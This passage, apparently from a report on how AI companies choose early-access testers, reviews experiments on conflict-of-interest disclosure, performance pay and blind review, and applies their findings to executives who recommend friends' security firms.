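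The government could also check its choices more easily, since it could inspect a mask before paying for more. An AI company learns how well a firm uses a model only after giving it access. It could make the first grant small, for instance two weeks with five users, and extend it if the firm sent back useful findings. Friends' firms and strangers would then have to earn longer access in the same way, although a friend's firm admitted two weeks before its competitors would still have had a head start.

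## Experiments on disclosure and favouritism

Too much changed at once in the US share offerings and the British priority lane to show what any single rule achieved. Experimenters can change one rule at a time. They have most often tested disclosure, and several results should worry a company that lets executives declare a friendship and still make the decision. Two other remedies, performance pay and hidden names, have each had at least one good test outside the laboratory.

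### Advice about a jar of coins

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The subjects were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds, got a written suggestion from an adviser, and then guessed the jar's value. They earned up to $5 for a guess close to the truth.

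One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other two groups had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess was above the true value. In one of these groups, the estimator saw a note in large bold type below the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid, while estimators in the other group did not know.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
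|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers suggested about $3 more than they privately believed when their conflict was hidden, and about $7 more when it was disclosed. Estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, which did not offset the $4 increase.

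The effect is clearer for the advisers than for the estimators. The advisers' extra inflation is statistically significant, while the estimators' loss of pay just misses the usual threshold and their extra scepticism could be due to chance.

Disclosure made the students' typical error larger because their guesses were more scattered. Their average guess under disclosure, $18.14, was still almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16. The students tended to undervalue coins, so an inflated suggestion sometimes pushed them towards the right answer by accident.

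Cain and his co-authors ran a second experiment to avoid this problem, in which 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for all four rounds and wrote out any disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. Cain reports that disclosure affected people's pay in much the same way as in the first experiment.

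### How a declaration can backfire

Suppose a vice-president recommends a friend's security firm to the committee that chooses early users, and declares the friendship on the form. The coin-jar results suggest several ways the declaration could make the committee's decision worse.

The vice-president may praise the firm more than she otherwise would because she expects the committee to discount what she says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, call this strategic exaggeration. She may also feel less guilty about overselling the firm because the committee has had fair warning. The paper calls this moral licensing. Strategic exaggeration takes some calculation, but moral licensing can affect a decent person who thinks she has done her duty by filling in the form.

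The committee then has to decide how much to discount her praise without knowing how much the friendship matters to her. Cain argues that people also tend to think of bias as deliberate dishonesty, when it is more often unconscious. If the committee members are sure that she is honest, they may not discount her praise at all.

People find it hard to ignore a suggestion even when they want to. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who was trying to push their answer up or down. The students' answers followed the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

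*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from more than 17,000 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards advice from someone described as a poor source, and 37% of the way when the description was neutral. If a committee member scored a firm at 60 out of 100 and the vice-president then suggested 90, those averages would put the final score at about 70 if she was described as a poor source and 71 if she was described neutrally. The comparison is rough because a poor source is not quite the same as a biased one, but it supports letting her answer factual questions about the firm while keeping her from scoring it.

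Finally, the declaration may put pressure on the people who hear it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in six experiments that disclosure could reduce trust in advice while making people feel more obliged to follow it. In one, an adviser earned a reward only if the recipient picked the worse of two lotteries. About half the recipients followed the bad advice when they did not know about the reward, compared with about four in five when the adviser told them. Those who were told trusted the adviser less, but they did not like to deprive him of his reward.

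The pressure largely disappeared when recipients learned about the conflict from a third party instead of from the adviser. A company could easily copy this by having an ethics officer tell the committee about the friendship while the vice-president is out of the room. A junior manager who had to reject the friend's firm in front of the vice-president would be under far more pressure than a student with a lottery ticket in an experiment.

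### Results that disagree

Later experiments support the finding about advisers more firmly than the finding about the people they advise. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies, lists one replication of the 2011 article, Sah's 2019 study, and marks it as successful. Sah again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose the conflict, but she found little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients less accurate or more sceptical.

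Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found no backfire and reported that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. Neither of the two mechanisms on the adviser's side was at work. Advisers did not expect recipients to react strongly, so they had little reason to exaggerate, and they did not consider deception any more acceptable once they had disclosed their interest.

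It is not clear why people reacted so differently in similar tasks. Subjects may act according to what the setting seems to allow. A student who thinks she is playing a bargaining game may be more likely to treat a disclosed conflict as part of the rules than one who thinks of herself as a doctor.

Concern for her reputation might also keep an adviser honest. Deck and Tracy (2020) tested this in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* with 72 subjects at Chapman University. Advisers looked at photographs of two jars of coins and estimated the value of each. Their clients could not see the jars, but could choose between two advisers and rate them from one to five stars. An adviser earned 75 cents each time a client chose her and another 50 cents if the client then picked Jar A. Without disclosure, advisers showed no systematic bias towards Jar A. When the 50-cent payment was disclosed, advisers overstated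 Jar A's value, and clients did not fully correct for it.

This result weakens the hope that executives' concern for their reputations will make a declaration safe. Deck and Tracy attributed the honest advice to reputation, yet the same reputations were at stake when the advice became biased. An executive's reputation may also protect the company less than an adviser's did in the laboratory, because Deck and Tracy gave people a rough indication of what the jar they had turned down was worth, while an AI company gets no such hint about a firm it rejects.

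Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of the experiments with encouraging results do not carry over to real life. They say disclosure works best in the laboratory when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has defended the backfire finding since 2005, so he is not neutral in this dispute. But the argument fits early access, because an executive who recommends a former colleague's firm usually believes in that firm.

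In some situations, people clearly do take notice of a declared conflict. Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports that disclosed conflicts reduced readers' trust in economics papers by an average of 30%. But someone reading a paper alone is more like an outside auditor with a register than a manager who has to say no to a colleague. A drop in trust is also not automatically an improvement, because the right reduction might be 5% for one author and 80% for another.

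Deck and Tracy also mention that, in the 2011 article, people did discount a conflicted adviser's advice when they also had advice from someone with no conflict. A company could therefore ask an employee with no tie to the friend's firm to write a separate assessment, and give the committee both assessments.

### Conflicts that people can avoid

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when people can avoid a conflict of interest, which the advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not do.

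The first experiment repeated an earlier one. Each of 97 advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid and advised someone who could see only a small corner of it. The adviser earned $5 if that person guessed too high, and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Advisers who had to disclose these payments overstated the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who did not. People who received the disclosure said they trusted their advisers less, but they still guessed 100 too high on average, compared with 14 for the others.

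In the second experiment, with 101 new pairs, advisers could keep the conflict and earn $10 for a guess at least 100 dots too high, or refuse it and earn $5 for an accurate guess. The share who took the conflicted deal was 63% when nobody would know their choice and 33% when they had to disclose it. The average suggestion was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the share of recipients who guessed within 10 dots of the correct number rose from 14% to 35%.

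A third experiment used 248 alumni of an American university as advisers and added a version in which disclosure was voluntary. In this experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and about 24% when it was voluntary. In the voluntary version, every adviser who refused the conflict chose to tell the recipient so.

Disclosure mainly reduced the number of advisers with a conflict and did little to improve the advice of those who kept one. In the third experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict inflated their advice by about 144 dots without disclosure and 146 with it. So a company should be most careful about executives who declare a tie and still want to take part.

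In early access, some ties are easier to avoid than others. The head of product in the invented case could sell her $2 million of shares in her old firm, or turn down a venture fund's offer to let her invest. She can't be expected to leave her husband, and she can't change where she has worked, but she can avoid the conflict by recusing herself from the decision. A form that offers only "declare and continue" leaves her in the same position as the coin-jar advisers.

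An important weakness of the comparison is that nobody in these experiments could lie about the conflict. The researchers wrote the disclosure themselves or told advisers exactly what to write, and in the voluntary version they told the recipient if an adviser had chosen to say nothing. An executive can leave a box on a form blank, or arrange the tie so that the form does not cover it. Cain's dissertation reports that a disclosure rule can lead advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. An executive might, for instance, discuss a future job informally rather than get a written offer that she would have to disclose.

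Almost all of this research studies financial conflicts, while many of the ties at AI companies are friendships. *Disclosing interpersonal conflicts of interest* (Effron and Raj, 2021) comes closer by considering an employee who has to evaluate a colleague he likes or dislikes for reasons unrelated to the work. Effron and Raj hypothesised that people would be less willing to disclose dislike than liking, because they worry about how it makes them look. Most proposals for declaring ties cover only friends and relatives. An executive could do as much harm by marking down a firm whose founder once beat him to a promotion, so the disclosure form should cover quarrels as well, and the ethics officer should expect fewer honest answers about them.

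### Performance pay on a fruit farm

If disclosure does not stop favouritism, a company could try making favouritism expensive for managers. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, tested this on a fruit farm by changing managers' pay during a season. The managers first earned a fixed wage, and later earned a bonus based on the average productivity of the workers they supervised.

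The managers favoured workers they had social ties with, regardless of ability, when they were on fixed pay. Once they were on the bonus, they gave their attention to the most able workers, whether or not they had ties to them, although the ties had not changed. Workers picked more fruit when their managers favoured them, but the farm as a whole did worse.

This is the most encouraging of the experiments because it took place in a real business and involved friendships instead of a payment invented by the researchers. It also bears on how a company pays its decision-makers, a control missing from most proposals about early access, which concentrate on who takes part in a decision.

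The farm could weigh its fruit every day, but an AI company would have to find something similar to count. Suppose it paid a vice-president $100 for every severe flaw found by the firms she chose. If her friend's firm would find 100 and its rival 300, favouring the friend would cost her $20,000. That might be enough to stop a casual favour, but it would not stop her favouring a friend who could offer her a job worth $500,000 a year. The bonus would also tempt her to choose only big firms with a lot of old code, and to be generous about what counts as severe.

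Shares in the company give executives a much weaker version of the same incentive, because the shares' value depends on everything the company does, whereas a farm manager's bonus depended on a small team. Executives with large holdings in their own companies still accepted cheap shares from banks.

### Reviewers who could not see the names

Hiding applicants' names works differently, because reviewers can't favour friends they don't recognise. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, tested this at a computer science conference. Each paper had four reviewers, two of whom could see who had written it. The reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from leading universities and companies.

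The experiment had no independent measure of quality, so it does not prove that the reviewers who saw names were wrong. Famous authors may write better papers, in which case their names are useful information. The experiment did not measure friendship either, and a reviewer may be impressed by a well-known laboratory where he knows nobody. But an AI company that hid applicants' names would remove the advantages of both reputation and friendship, and a small firm with no reputation would probably gain the most.

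A security company's application is harder to anonymise than a paper. The company giving access has to check the applicant's identity, and the strongest evidence in the application, such as credit for finding a well-known flaw, may identify the firm. One person could check the applicant's identity and pass a version without names to someone else for scoring. That might work for a small firm with two certified testers and a recent client reference, because other small firms' applications would look much the same. Removing the names wouldn't hide the identity of a company that makes a phone operating system with a billion users.

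The method also depends on executives not telling reviewers about applicants they know. If the vice-president mentions to the reviewer that her friend has applied and describes what the friend's firm does, the reviewer will recognise the application when it arrives.

### What nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested how people at an AI company choose early users, and the studies above examined quite different decisions. Students guessing the value of a jar had a few dollars at stake, had never met the person they were advising and would not need a favour from that person later. Farm managers made small choices many times a day, so a bonus had many chances to change their habits. Conference reviewers scored papers by the standards of a field they knew well. An executive may choose testers only a few times a year, the choice may be worth millions of dollars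 to the chosen firm, and the executive and the tester can discuss it privately before and after.

Higher stakes could make executives more careful, since someone might investigate, or more tempted, and it is hard to tell which from the experiments. Their most reliable lesson is probably that a person who has declared a tie should not then argue the case, because moral licensing doesn't require a large reward and executives have more practice at arguing than students.

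Evidence is scarce outside AI too. Graham et al. (2025), reviewing research on conflicts of interest in biomedicine, called for studies of remedies other than disclosure and of how policies work once an organisation adopts them. Medicine has used declaration forms for decades and still needs these studies, so AI companies can't expect to find the answers in existing research.

An AI company could run part of the test itself by having two groups of reviewers score the same 200 old applications. One group would see each firm's name and who recommended it, and the other would see neither. If the first group scores firms with ties to staff higher than the second group does, but not other firms, knowing about the tie has changed the scores.

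The size of the programme would limit how small a bias the company could detect. Suppose the two groups' scores for the same application typically differ by about 12 points out of 100 for ordinary reasons, and 40 of the 200 firms have a tie. An extra 5 points for those firms would be noticeable, because it is more than twice the standard error of about 2.1 points, but an extra 2 points would not. If only ten firms had a tie, even 5 points could easily be due to chance.

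Reviewers would also know that they were scoring old applications and could not help a friend, so they might score more fairly than usual. The company could avoid this by using both groups in a live round and averaging their scores. Even then, the test would not detect favouritism by an executive who can get a firm in with a phone call, because the reviewers would never see that firm's application.
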